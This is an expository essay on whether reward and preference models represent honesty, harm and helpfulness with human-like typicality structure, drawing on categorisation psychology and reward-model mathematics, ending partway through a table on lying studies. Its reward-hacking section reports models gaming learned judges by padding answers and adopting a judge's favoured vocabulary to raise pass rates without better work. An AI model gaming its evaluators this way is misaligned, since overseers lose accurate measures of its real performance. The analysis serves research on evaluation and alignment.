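# Do reward and preference models represent value concepts with human-like typicality structure?

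## Graded categories, learned judges and reward hacking

A reward model is a neural network that scores text, usually a language model's answer to a request. Developers train it on people's judgments about which of two answers is better, then use its scores to train other models or to choose among their outputs. Many of those judgments depend on concepts such as honesty, harm and help. People treat these concepts as graded. An outright lie is a clear case of dishonesty, a tactful omission is a doubtful one, and sensible people disagree about some acts. The question is whether a network trained on these judgments learns the same gradations, and what happens to the models trained on its scores if it doesn't.

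Suppose a used-car buyer asks whether the car has ever been in a crash, and the seller answers, "I've never had an accident in it." This is true, but the seller knows that the previous owner drove the car into a wall, and he wants the buyer to believe it has never crashed. On a strict definition he did not lie, because he said nothing false, but his answer can easily seem dishonest. A reward model nonetheless gives the answer a single score, which may be close to the score for a flat lie ("No, never"), close to the score for full disclosure, or anywhere in between.

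### Typicality, membership and borderline cases

Psychologists developed ways to measure such gradations using simpler categories, such as birds and furniture. In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Eleanor Rosch (1975) asked 209 students to rate how well items fitted their idea of each of ten categories, with 50 to 60 items per category. The scale ran from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor fit, or not a member at all). Her instructions explained that a German shepherd is a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese less so, regardless of which one you would rather own. The students agreed closely. When Rosch split them randomly into halves, the average ratings of the two halves correlated at .97 or higher in every category.

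These ratings measure category typicality, or how good an example of a category people consider an item to be. *Categorisation and idealised cognitive models* (Evans and Green, 2006) reprints the top and bottom of Rosch's lists. Robin and sparrow rank highest among birds, with emu and penguin near the bottom, while the furniture list starts with chair and sofa and ends with telephone. Familiarity does not explain the order very well, since people see rugs as often as tables but still consider tables better examples of furniture. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that shared attributes predict typicality better, with the most typical items having the features that are most common among the other members.

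The very last item on the bird list is the bat, one place below the penguin. A penguin is a bird and a bat is not, yet on Rosch's scale they are neighbours, because the scale has a single bottom end for poor members and non-members alike. So typicality has to be kept apart from membership, which is whether an item belongs to the category at all. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, puts the difference in two lines. If M is degree of membership, running from 0 to 1, and T is typicality, then

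M(robin) = M(penguin) = 1, but T(robin) > T(penguin).

People almost universally classify penguins as birds, which supports Hampton's view over that of Evans and Green, who treat the penguin's membership as open to some doubt. Typicality also varies in categories with exact definitions. In a 1983 experiment that Evans and Green describe, participants rated 2, 4, 6 and 8 as better even numbers than 98 or 10,002, although all six are fully even. Differences in typicality therefore don't prove that a category has an unclear boundary.

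Some category boundaries are blurred, however. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) gave thirty students 540 pairs of items and categories and asked them to say yes or no to whether each item belonged to its category. The students judged the same pairs again in a second session. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers both times. They disagreed about bookends, and some changed their answers. According to the account quoted in *Concepts Don't Work That Way*, people reversed their answers 22% of the time on intermediate items, but less than 3% of the time on the best examples and clear non-members. The low rate on clear items rules out carelessness as the explanation. A borderline case, then, is an item whose membership people disagree about, or on which one person's answer changes between occasions.

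Osherson and Smith concluded from cases like the penguin that typicality and membership reflect different mental processes. Hampton replies that both can depend on a single quantity, the item's similarity to the category, whether people compare the item with a summary of the category or with remembered examples. On his account, typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0 for dissimilar items, rises through a borderline region, and then stays at 1 however much more typical the item becomes. Similarly, a teacher can use one judgement of quality to give both a graded mark and a pass or fail. Hampton plotted typicality ratings against yes-or-no verdicts for 482 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's items, and an S-shaped membership curve like the one he describes gave an excellent first approximation. He explicitly leaves aside experiments in which typicality and categorisation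 diverge.

An S-shaped curve can arise even if every verdict is a sharp yes or no. The entry on *Vagueness* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with the word "tall". If the cut-off for calling a man tall varies from judgement to judgement, following a bell curve centred on 180 cm with a standard deviation of 5 cm, then a man of 170 cm counts as tall about 2% of the time, a man of 180 cm half the time and a man of 185 cm about 84% of the time. The curve's midpoint and slope are separate facts about the category, so a learned judge could get either one wrong while getting the other right.

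### How comparisons become a score

The standard way to train language models on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. They collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, and human annotators choose the better response in each pair. In one example from a public dataset, the prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model's answer names Jacob Zuma. Another model's answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and includes a warning that political offices change hands, and the annotator prefers this second answer. Developers then build the reward model, often by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a small component that returns one number.

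Nobody tells the network what number to return. It learns from the choices alone, by way of a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the network currently gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that annotators will choose A in 82% of cases. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the annotator chooses A and 1.70 if the annotator chooses B. After a choice of B, the training procedure adjusts the network to narrow or reverse the gap between the scores. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle at values that make the recorded choices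 as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 yield the same 82%. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the fit, so the data can determine only relative scores. And since annotators compare responses to the same prompt, their comparisons do not determine how a response to one prompt should score against a response to another. A reward model of this kind orders responses, as typicality ratings do, but it has no built-in cut-off for category membership, so a score of zero does not mean "neither honest nor dishonest". To find the model's category boundary, a researcher has to add outside information, such as a cut-off fitted to human verdicts or a reference response that people find borderline.

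Disagreement among annotators also affects the scores. If 60% of annotators prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, or about 0.41. If they split evenly, the best-fitting gap is zero. An even split can occur because half of the annotators find the car seller's answer dishonest and half find it acceptable, or because the two responses are nearly identical and everyone is choosing at random. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a reward model represents a borderline case as borderline. If a dataset has only one verdict per pair, the model can learn about a split only by pooling over similar pairs.

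Developers lose further detail when they turn annotators' verdicts into training labels. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert notes that annotators often mark preferences on a scale with "much better" at either end, and that some scales have a midpoint for ties. An eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude had no midpoint, so annotators had to lean one way. In practice, almost everyone then reduces the marks to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a hesitant preference gets the same label as an emphatic one.

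The larger difficulty is that a preference is not a typicality rating. Rosch told her students to ignore how much they liked an item, whereas annotators for a reward model more or less report which response they like better. According to Lambert, the single number that results reflects honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, but also tone, format, length, taste, the annotator's culture and the interface. A reward model could therefore represent honesty internally just as people do and still give a misleading answer a higher score because it was more courteous. To isolate honesty, an experimenter has to compare responses that differ in honesty and in as little else as possible.

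### Other kinds of learned judge

A learned judge is any trained evaluator of responses, such as a scalar reward model or a safety classifier. Developers train a safety classifier on texts labelled, for example, harmful or harmless, and it returns a probability for each label. An operator then chooses a cut-off, say 0.5, and the system blocks any text whose probability of being harmful is above it. Because this boundary is explicit, researchers can check directly whether it falls where people would draw it. But training does little to teach the classifier to rank the clear cases well, because it rewards only separating harmful from harmless texts, and all harmful texts have the same label regardless of severity.

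A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model given a response and written instructions for grading it. It doesn't need training on the particular category, because the instructions can name and describe that category. As Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a framework paper on reward hacking, the verdict still depends on how the model interprets and applies the instructions. Prompted judges are the most convenient kind to compare with people, because a researcher can give them the tasks psychologists use: a rating from 1 to 7, a yes or no on membership, or the same question again on another occasion. However, a model may describe human typicality accurately when asked about it but apply a different standard when it grades.

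### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but what it was meant to measure falls or does not rise to match. For example, if a scorer gives longer answers higher scores without checking whether they are correct, a model trained against it can raise its score by padding its answers without improving them.

Wahi points out that other methods can exploit the same weakness without changing the network's parameters. A developer can sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score, which will tend to be long, or can revise the model's instructions until they include a request to elaborate. Wahi also reports a case from a deployed system that was evaluated by a prompted judge. One of the judge's criteria was whether the system's stated reasons matched the expected ones, and a revised prompt raised the pass rate on this criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new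 prompt had led the system to adopt the vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but did not change its precision in identifying defects, which was its actual task.

Errors in a reward model's scores invite hacking when they change which response scores highest. If the model overrates every response by the same amount, its ranking is still correct, and Wahi notes that picking the highest-scoring response then does no systematic harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, traces the harmful errors to compression. A single score has to represent a complicated set of human values, so very different behaviours can receive the same number. Its example is a valid mathematical proof and a fabricated one that score alike. The seller's answer would be a similar case if a judge checked each statement for truth but ignored what the buyer would come to believe.

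Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the trained model's behaviour departs from the original model's. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the trained model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits how far training can change the model, but it does not correct errors in the reward model's scores.

### Four questions in one

The question of whether learned judges represent value concepts as people do is too broad for a single test. It includes at least four narrower questions, and a judge can match people on some but not others.

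1. Does the judge order clear cases as people do? If people find a forged medical record a better example of dishonesty than a fib about one's age, a judge of honesty should treat the forgery as the more dishonest of the two. Rank correlations between its scores and human typicality ratings would measure this.
2. Does it put the boundary where people do? This concerns the point at which a majority of verdicts changes from "honest" to "dishonest", and it calls for yes-or-no judgements from people and some cut-off for the judge.
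3. Is it uncertain where people are divided? A judge that returns a 99% probability of "harmless" for a text on which people split evenly has missed something, even if half of the people would agree with its verdict.
4. Do its boundary errors cause reward hacking? Here a correlation is not enough. One would want to correct the judge's errors near the boundary, leave its other errors in place, and see whether models trained against it exploit it less.

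The seller example shows that the first two questions can have different answers. Suppose one reward model scores full disclosure at 3, the seller's true but misleading answer at 1 and a flat lie at −1, while another scores them at 3, 2.9 and −1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the second scores the misleading answer almost as high as full disclosure, so a model trained on its scores would have hardly any incentive to prefer the honest answer.

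Agreement between a judge's scores and human ratings is evidence about the judge's outputs, not about how it represents a category. According to Evans and Green, Rosch herself came to hold that typicality ratings do not show how the mind stores a category, and the same caution applies to neural networks. A claim about representation requires measurements of the network's internal activity, or at least tests that rule out simpler explanations, such as a preference for familiar wording.

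### Three meanings of "edge"

In the claim that learned judges fail "at the edges", the word "edges" can refer to three different things, and much of the fourth question depends on distinguishing them.

The category boundary is the region where membership changes from yes to no, for example from honest to dishonest. The seller's answer lies there, but it is also an ordinary English sentence, so there is no reason to expect it to get an unusual score.

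The high-reward tail is the small share of responses with the highest scores. A developer who samples a hundred answers and keeps only the highest-scoring one is selecting from this tail, and training on the scores moves a model toward it. An answer in the tail need not be a borderline case of honesty. It may be exemplary in its honesty but three times too long, in which case the error is in how the reward model scores length, not in how it represents honesty.

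An off-distribution input is one unlike anything in the judge's training data, such as a string of random characters or a reply in a language that no annotator ever saw. The judge's score for it may be close to arbitrary, but that doesn't make random characters a borderline case of lying, since they are as clearly outside that category as a cucumber is outside the category of furniture.

One response can be all three. For example, training might push a model towards an odd, high-scoring style of half-truth that no annotator had seen, and an observer who saw only the end result could blame any of the three. Wahi warns against inferring that an exploited scoring error must involve unusual responses. Errors often grow as responses move away from the original model's usual output, but a judge can also make large errors on ordinary responses, and optimisation can exploit those errors by making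 such responses more common.

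## Models of human categorisation and the form of a reward model

A reward model learns from a finite set of judged responses and then scores responses that nobody has judged. People extend categories in a similar way. A child hears adults call some remarks lies, and later has to decide whether a new kind of remark is a lie. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have proposed several formulas for how people generalise from old cases to new ones. The formulas mostly make similar predictions for clear cases but different ones for borderline and extreme cases, and a reward model's arithmetic resembles some of the formulas more than others.

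### Prototypes

According to the prototype model, people classify an item by its similarity to a summary of each category. Much of the early evidence came from experiments with meaningless dot patterns. Experimenters made an original pattern, the prototype, and shifted its dots to produce distorted copies, which people then learned to sort. Posner and Keele published the best-known study of this kind in 1968. According to its abstract, as quoted by Psychology Software Tools, people can learn to sort such copies without ever having seen the original.

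Rosch and Mervis applied the idea to everyday categories. They considered the attributes that members of a category share, and also proposed that the most typical members overlap least with other categories. A robin is a good example of a bird partly because it has little in common with a fish, whereas a penguin swims like one.

To turn this into a formula, describe each item by a list of features x1, x2 and so on. A category's prototype is the average of each feature over the known members. The distance between two items is

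d(x, y) = w1|x1 − y1| + w2|x2 − y2| + …,

where each weight w expresses how much attention people pay to that feature. Similarity falls off with distance:

s(x, y) = exp(−c · d(x, y)).

Identical items have a similarity of 1 and very different items a similarity near 0. The constant c sets how fast similarity falls. The probability that a person puts x in category A rather than B is then

P(A) = s(x, prototype of A) / [s(x, prototype of A) + s(x, prototype of B)].

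A simpler rule puts every item in the category with the closest prototype. It draws the same boundary but does not account for hesitation near it. Zhang, Nelson and Griffiths (2024) credit this rule to Reed (1972) in *Analyzing the Benefits of Prototypes for Semi-Supervised Category Learning*.

Averages discard information that people seem to use. In *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, Zubek and Kuncheva (2018) give the example of a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. The sphere is more likely to be a watermelon because watermelons vary much more in size, but a model that stores only the two average sizes gives no reason to prefer either. Posner and Keele had already noticed this problem and argued that memory must hold something besides the prototype.

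### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people don't need a summary at all. On their account a new item brings similar remembered items to mind, and people judge it entirely from what they know about those. Robert Nosofsky extended the theory in the 1980s to features that vary continuously, and called the result the generalized context model. It uses similarity in the same way as the prototype model, but adds it up over all the remembered members, or exemplars, of each category:

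P(A) = (sum of s(x, a) over remembered members a of A) / (the same sum over remembered members of A and B together).

Adding up similarities makes one close match count for more than two moderate ones. Suppose c = 1 and every feature has weight 1. If one remembered item is identical to the new item and another differs from it by two features, their similarities sum to 1 + 0.14 = 1.14. If both differ by one feature, the sum is only 0.37 + 0.37 = 0.74, although the total number of mismatches is the same. Medin and Schaffer tested this prediction in four experiments, and people's behaviour matched it.

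An exemplar model can also explain why people do so well on a prototype they have never seen. For example, a person might remember four items, (1,1,1,0), (1,1,0,1), (1,0,1,1) and (0,1,1,1), but never have seen (1,1,1,1). The unseen item is one feature away from all four, so its summed similarity is 4 × 0.37, or about 1.47. Each remembered item matches itself perfectly but is two features away from the other three, for a sum of about 1.41. The unseen item is therefore the better category member under the model. Nosofsky and Johansen attribute the prototype's frequent advantage to its resemblance to many stored items, whereas a given stored item may closely resemble only itself.

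*Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* explores using the same sum to model typicality ratings. On this account, a robin would be a typical bird because it resembles many remembered birds. A smooth typicality gradient therefore does not prove that people store a prototype.

### The car seller's answer under both models

The used-car seller's true but misleading answer shows how the two models can differ. We can describe each statement by the three features that the linguists Coleman and Kay used in their study of the word "lie": it is false, the speaker disbelieves it, and the speaker means to deceive. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and c and all the weights are 1. The seller's answer is true, he believes it, and he means to deceive, so it is (0,0,1).

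Suppose someone remembers six statements. The lies are two flat lies, both (1,1,1), and one misleading truth, (0,0,1), that people around her called a lie. The non-lies are two plain truths, both (0,0,0), and an honest mistake, (1,0,0).

The prototype model compares the seller's answer with the average lie, (2/3, 2/3, 1), and the average non-lie, (1/3, 0, 0). The answer's distance is 2/3 + 2/3 + 0 = 4/3 from the average lie and 1/3 + 0 + 1 = 4/3 from the average non-lie. The distances are equal, so the similarities are too, and the probability of calling the answer a lie is 0.50.

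Under the exemplar model, the answer is two features away from each flat lie and identical to the remembered misleading truth. Its summed similarity to the lies is 0.135 + 0.135 + 1 = 1.271. The answer is one feature away from each plain truth and two away from the honest mistake, so its summed similarity to the non-lies is 0.368 + 0.368 + 0.135 = 0.871. The probability of "lie" is 1.271 / (1.271 + 0.871), or about 0.59.

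Both models use the same six memories and the same similarity function, and the answer's average distance from the three lies is the same as from the three non-lies, 4/3. The models differ in the order of the arithmetic. The prototype model averages the features first and then converts a distance into a similarity, so the one identical case shifts the average only slightly. The exemplar model converts each distance first and then adds the similarities. Because similarity falls steeply near zero distance, the identical case contributes 1.00 of the 1.27 on the "lie" side. If she had never heard that misleading truth called a lie, the exemplar model's probability would be 0.24 and the prototype model's 0.34.

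The size of the difference depends on c. If she distinguishes cases more finely, with c = 3, the exemplar model gives 0.91 while the prototype model stays at 0.50.

### The dispute and the models in between

Laboratory experiments have mostly favoured the exemplar model. Zubek and Kuncheva report that it repeatedly fitted participants' responses better than the prototype model did. They add that its supporters also cited people's ability to learn exceptions, which the prototype model cannot represent because it stores only a single average per category.

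Smith and Minda objected in 2000 that these experiments used categories very unlike natural ones. Their main example was a design used in more than 30 experiments. Each item has four features, each coded 1 or 0, which makes sixteen possible items. Participants learn five items from category A and four from category B, and are then tested on the other seven. Category A items tend to have 1s and category B items 0s, but three of the nine training items have two of each. The categories are very hard to learn. In one experiment, only 36 of 96 participants got through all nine items without an error even once in 32 attempts. Participants may give up on finding a pattern and memorise the items one by one. If so, the exemplar model fits because of the task, and its success is weak evidence about how people learn concepts like "bird" or "lie".

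Nosofsky and Johansen reply, in defence of exemplar models, that similarity isn't fixed. People shift their attention between features, which changes w, and become better at telling items apart, which changes c. With these changes, an exemplar model can account for results that seem to require prototypes. This is plausible, but a model whose parameters change from one situation to the next can fit a great many patterns. Zubek and Kuncheva point out that psychologists often judged models by their fit to responses already collected, which risks overfitting. It would be fairer to test how well each model predicts new responses.

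The dispute also looks less stark mathematically than it did to the participants. As Zubek and Kuncheva note, the models differ only in how many points they use to represent a category. A prototype model uses one point, an exemplar model uses one for each remembered member, and models in between use a handful, each summarising a cluster. Zhang and colleagues describe the same range in terms of probability. A prototype is like the mean of a single bell curve, exemplars are like many small bumps centred on the individual cases, and a mixture of several curves lies in between. They also trained neural networks to represent 60,000 images of handwritten digits using up to 500 learned prototypes, without giving the networks the digit labels. These networks grouped the digits more cleanly than networks without prototypes did, though how much this helped later categorisation depended on how complicated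 the category boundaries were.

People may also move along this range. Zubek and Kuncheva cite Briscoe and Feldman, who argued that learners store more complex representations for more complex categories. People could then store a category like "lie" as a summary of ordinary cases plus a few remembered exceptions, such as the misleading truth in the example.

Which cases get stored also matters for trained systems. Wilson's editing rule, an old machine-learning method, deletes any example that its nearest neighbours would misclassify, on the theory that the example is probably noise. Hart's condensing rule, by contrast, tends to keep examples near the boundary. Wilson's rule would delete the misleading truth from the six remembered statements, because its closest neighbours are the two plain truths. The exemplar model would then give the seller's answer a 24% chance of being a lie. A developer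 who cleans a preference dataset by removing verdicts that clash with those on similar responses risks losing cases like the misleading truth.

### Categories built around a goal

Prototype and exemplar models both assume that a good member of a category resembles other members. Lawrence Barsalou found that this fails for goal-derived categories, which people put together to serve a purpose, such as foods to eat on a diet. In his 1985 study, similarity to the average member was the main influence on typicality in common categories such as birds, while in goal-derived categories a significant part was played by an item's closeness to an ideal, the extreme value that best serves the category's purpose. The ideal diet food would have no calories, although few actual diet foods come close to that. According to the entry on *Ad Hoc Categories* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, ideals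 can matter even when they are rare or nonexistent among real members, and later studies found that they also influence ordinary taxonomic categories.

Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, turned this idea into a formula and tested it against the other two. They had people judge how similar the members of a category are, and used the judgments to place each member as a point in a space. Their ideal model then picks one direction v in that space and measures how far along it each item lies:

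typicality of x = (x · v) / |v|,

where x · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and |v| is the length of v. The further an item lies in the ideal direction, the more typical it is, and no point along the way counts as far enough.

They compared the three models on eleven common categories and ten goal-derived ones, using typicality ratings from about thirty people per category and a measure of fit that penalises flexible models. Results were consistent across spaces of different dimension for nine categories of each type. Of these, the exemplar model did best in eight of the common categories and the ideal model in seven of the goal-derived ones. One exception was hunting weapons, which the researchers suggest may be too well established to count as an improvised category. The prototype model was rarely competitive.

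There is a good case that "helpful" is a goal-derived category. Helping someone means furthering their purpose, so the most helpful answer to a question is the one that best serves that purpose, however unusual the answer is. Someone rating an answer's helpfulness has little reason to consider whether it resembles the average helpful answer.

But a single ideal direction fits helpfulness less well than it fits diet food. Food can't have fewer than zero calories, so the ideal has a natural end. Many things that make an answer helpful, such as detail, caution or warmth, are good up to a point and harmful beyond it. The purpose also changes between requests. For example, exact quantities belong in a recipe but not in a letter of condolence. It may always be better for an answer to serve the person's purpose more fully, but it isn't always better for it to be more detailed or polite.

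Voorspoels and colleagues did not test helpfulness. Their closest category was "properties and actions that make you win the election", which is also abstract and social. The ideal model predicted people's ratings better than the other two models did there, but its correlation with the ratings was not above .6, which was true of only one other category it won. This weakly suggests that the best of the three models may still not fit categories of this sort well. "Lie" and "harm" may also differ in structure from "helpful" and from each other, since a good example of harm is plausibly an extreme one, while a good example of a lie seems to be an ordinary one.

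### A reward model as a direction

The small component that returns a reward model's score, its scoring head, usually does something simple. The network below it turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, h(x), its internal features, and the head multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results:

r(x) = u · h(x) + b.

The reward has the same form as the ideal model because, apart from a constant and a change of scale, it is the distance of h(x) along the direction u. Voorspoels and colleagues built their space from people's similarity judgments and fitted the direction to typicality ratings, whereas a reward model learns both its features and its direction from text and preferences.

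If the features could move freely along u, the score would rise without limit. Training does little to discourage this. When annotators all prefer one response to another, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the training penalty, even if the preferred response is already good enough. The penalty falls from about 0.13 at a gap of 2 to 0.02 at a gap of 4.

*From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments* (Inbar and Golan, 2025) describes the consequence for image classifiers, whose final layer is also linear. Membership increases along a weighted axis, so the model scores extreme examples above central ones. A table of scores for the word "lie" shows the contrast with the similarity models. For the linear score, each feature's weight is its average value in remembered lies minus its average value in remembered non-lies, which gives 1/3 for falsity, 2/3 for disbelief and 1 for the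 intent to deceive. The final row is a flat lie with an intent to deceive five times as strong as in any remembered case, such as an extremely elaborate fraud.

| Statement | Features | Similarity to the lie prototype | Summed similarity to remembered lies | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat lie | (1,1,1) | 0.51 | 2.14 | 2.00 |
| Misleading truth | (0,0,1) | 0.26 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Tall tale nobody should believe | (1,1,0) | 0.19 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
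| Honest mistake | (1,0,0) | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Plain truth | (0,0,0) | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| Elaborate fraud | (1,1,5) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 6.00 |

The linear score makes the elaborate fraud the best example of a lie, with three times the score of a flat lie. Both similarity models make it a very poor example because it is far from everything in memory. But it is even further from the non-lies, so each model gives it the same probability of being a lie as the flat lie (0.88 under the prototype model and 0.90 under the exemplar model). On the similarity models, then, an extreme case can be a clear member of a category and still be untypical of it, much like the penguin.

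Two things keep a real reward model from behaving like the last column. Most modern language models rescale their final features to a roughly fixed size before passing them to the head, which limits how high the score can go. More importantly, only the head is linear. The network beneath it can compute a feature such as "about the right length", which is highest for answers of middling length, so the head can reward that feature without rewarding ever longer answers. Only experiments can show whether a given reward model has learned such features.

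A preference for extremes can also be consistent with human judgment. If people grade helpfulness by closeness to an ideal, a linear score along the right direction would match their judgments very well. The score diverges from those judgments when the direction includes a feature that only happened to correlate with good answers in the training data, such as length or confidence, because the score keeps rising with that feature past the point where people stop rewarding it.

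### A reward model as a memory of its training examples

The same reward model can also look like an exemplar model. In *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, Domingos (2020) proved that the output of a network trained by gradient descent can be written as a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters slightly to reduce its errors.

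Suppose the network takes one tiny training step. Each training example x_i pushes the parameters in the direction that would improve the output for x_i. This push also changes the output for some other input x, by an amount that depends on whether the two outputs respond to the parameters in the same way. The measure of that overlap is the dot product of two gradients, that is, two lists saying how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the lists are alike, a push that raises the score of x_i also raises the score of x. Adding up the pushes from all examples over the whole course of training gives

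y(x) = b + a1·K(x, x1) + a2·K(x, x2) + …,

where b is the output before training, K(x, x_i) is the gradient overlap accumulated over training, and a_i reflects how much the training error called for a change in the output for x_i. Domingos calls K the path kernel, a kernel being a function that measures the similarity of two inputs.

Each training example for a reward model is a pair of responses, one chosen and one rejected. Applying the same steps to the usual preference formula shows that each pair raises the score of inputs that resemble the chosen response and lowers the score of inputs that resemble the rejected one. The strength of this push is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives to the annotator's choice. In the earlier example, the model gave response A an 82% chance, so the strength is 0.18 if the annotator chooses A and 0.82 if the annotator chooses B. Choices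 to which the model gave a low probability therefore have a stronger effect, and a single unusual pair could greatly change the scores of inputs close to it, as the remembered misleading truth did.

The resemblance to human exemplar memory is weaker than it looks. In an ordinary kernel machine, as in the generalized context model, the weights and the constant are the same for every input. Domingos notes that here the weights (the a's) and the constant (b) depend on the input x, so the formula constrains the outputs much less. Domingos also shows that moving the error terms into the kernel keeps the weights the same for every input, but the kernel then no longer treats its two inputs alike, which makes it an odd measure of similarity.

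The theorem is also exact only as the training steps become infinitely small. Domingos considers it a good approximation in practice but leaves open how well it holds for larger steps and for the more elaborate variants of gradient descent that developers normally use. Later work has narrowed this gap, so the approximation is now the less serious concern. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) derives a version that is exact for steps of ordinary size, for classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy penalty, and verifies it on realistic networks to the limit of numerical precision. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) restates the theorem for training with a step size that changes over time, which only adds a weight for each moment of training.

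A more basic objection is that the theorem guarantees that some K exists, but K need not resemble human judgments of similarity. Two inputs are similar under K if the same changes to the parameters would move both outputs. Domingos gives the example of the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart and still be similar under K. For a reward model, K depends heavily on what the underlying language model learned before it saw any preferences. Whether the reward model represents honesty as people do therefore depends on K, for example on whether a true but misleading statement is closer under K to a lie or to a straightforward truth.

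Domingos takes the result as a reason to doubt that deep networks discover new representations, since it describes them as matching inputs to stored examples. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. The path kernel depends on the parameters' whole path through training, so it includes whatever the network learned about honesty or harm.

The linear and exemplar readings can both be true of one model. Suppose a developer freezes the network, starts the head's weights, u, at zero and trains only the head. Every training step adds some multiple of h(chosen) − h(rejected) to u, so the final u is a weighted sum of those differences. The score u · h(x) is therefore both linear in h(x) and a weighted sum of dot products between the new response and the training responses. But unlike similarity in the generalized context model, the dot product isn't highest when two items are identical.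 If a new response's vector points in the same direction as a training response's and is twice as long, their dot product is twice that of the training response with itself. A reward model can thus score an exaggerated version of a good response above the good response itself, even though its weights are built from the training pairs.

### What each account predicts

Each account treats borderline cases differently. In a prototype model, an item is borderline if it is equally far from two summaries, and uncertainty changes gradually around it. In an exemplar model, classification depends on which stored cases are nearby, so the model may classify one odd case with high confidence and another that seems equally odd with low confidence. Adding or removing a single stored case can change the result. In a linear model, an item is borderline if its features add up to a middling total, whatever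 the combination. In the table, the misleading truth (true, meant to deceive) and the tall tale (false, meant to amuse) both have a linear score of 1.00. A reward model of this form could score them differently only if the network supplied better features.

For extreme inputs, the linear account predicts high scores for exaggerated versions of whatever people liked, while the similarity models predict low typicality but confident membership. The kernel reading suggests that scores become unreliable far from the training data. Domingos uses this to explain why deep networks can be brittle, and *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) also interprets the theorem as a sign that trained networks are "mere interpolators". The kernel reading does not predict the direction of the error in general, because a kernel that fades with distance returns the score to its starting value, while a dot product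 lets the score keep growing.

For most items, comparing a model's ratings with people's will not show which account is right. All three columns of the table put the flat lie first, the misleading truth next (tied with the tall tale in the linear column) and the honest mistake below them. In a study that used only those four statements, people's ratings would agree with every model. The plain truth separates the models a little, because the exemplar model rates it as more lie-like than an honest mistake, since it differs by just one feature from the remembered misleading truth. Barsalou (1983) regarded graded structure as running from typical members through unclear cases to typical non-members, and expected people's ratings of clear non-members, such as the plain truth, to be reliable.

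In *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rate the typicality of animals, fruits, vehicles and other items. Its ratings had average rank correlations with human norms of 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French. Any of the formulas above could produce correlations of that size, so the same difficulty arises with language models.

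Inbar and Golan compared the accounts directly. They built a prototype model, an exemplar model and a linear model on the internal features of each of five image-recognition networks trained in different ways. They tested these models on data from an earlier experiment, in which about thirty people per category picked the most and least typical of five pictures. The best model, a prototype model, predicted both picks correctly 15.3% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing and 32.75% for predictions based on other people's choices. Its lead over the alternatives was not consistently significant. The linear models were clearly the most accurate at naming the category, but not the best at predicting typicality.

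The models tied even though their predictions differ, because five pictures per category gave too little human data to show which model people follow. When Inbar and Golan simulated human answers from each of the fifteen models in turn, only the model that generated the answers predicted them as well as the data allowed. They suggest collecting more ratings and using the models to design the pictures. The equivalent for a reward model would be to write responses on which the accounts disagree, such as a good answer with one virtue exaggerated far beyond anything in the training data. Another test would be to retrain the reward model without a particular borderline pair. If it works like exemplar memory with a steep similarity function, its scores should change only for responses very similar to that pair, rather than shift along a whole direction.

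## How people classify cases of lying, harm and help

Comparing reward and preference models with people requires data on how people judge particular cases. The data on lying goes back more than forty years and covers several languages. Psychologists still disagree about what people are judging when they judge harm, and there is very little data on help.

### Eight stories about lying

In *Prototype Semantics* (1981), Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that a full-blown lie has all three elements from the car seller example: falsity, disbelief and the intent to deceive. They wrote a story for each of the eight possible combinations. Adha repeated the experiment with lightly adapted stories in *Indonesians do not believe in lying* (2020), which explains the scoring. Participants answered that the character lied, that the character did not lie, or that they couldn't say. They also said how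 sure they were that other people would agree. A confident "lie" scored 7, a confident "not a lie" scored 1, and "can't say" scored 4.

| Story | False | Disbelieved | Meant to deceive | English speakers | Indonesian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man who ate the cake denies it | yes | yes | yes | 6.96 | 6.89 |
| A girl says she is ill to avoid a test, and turns out to be ill | no | yes | yes | 5.16 | 3.27 |
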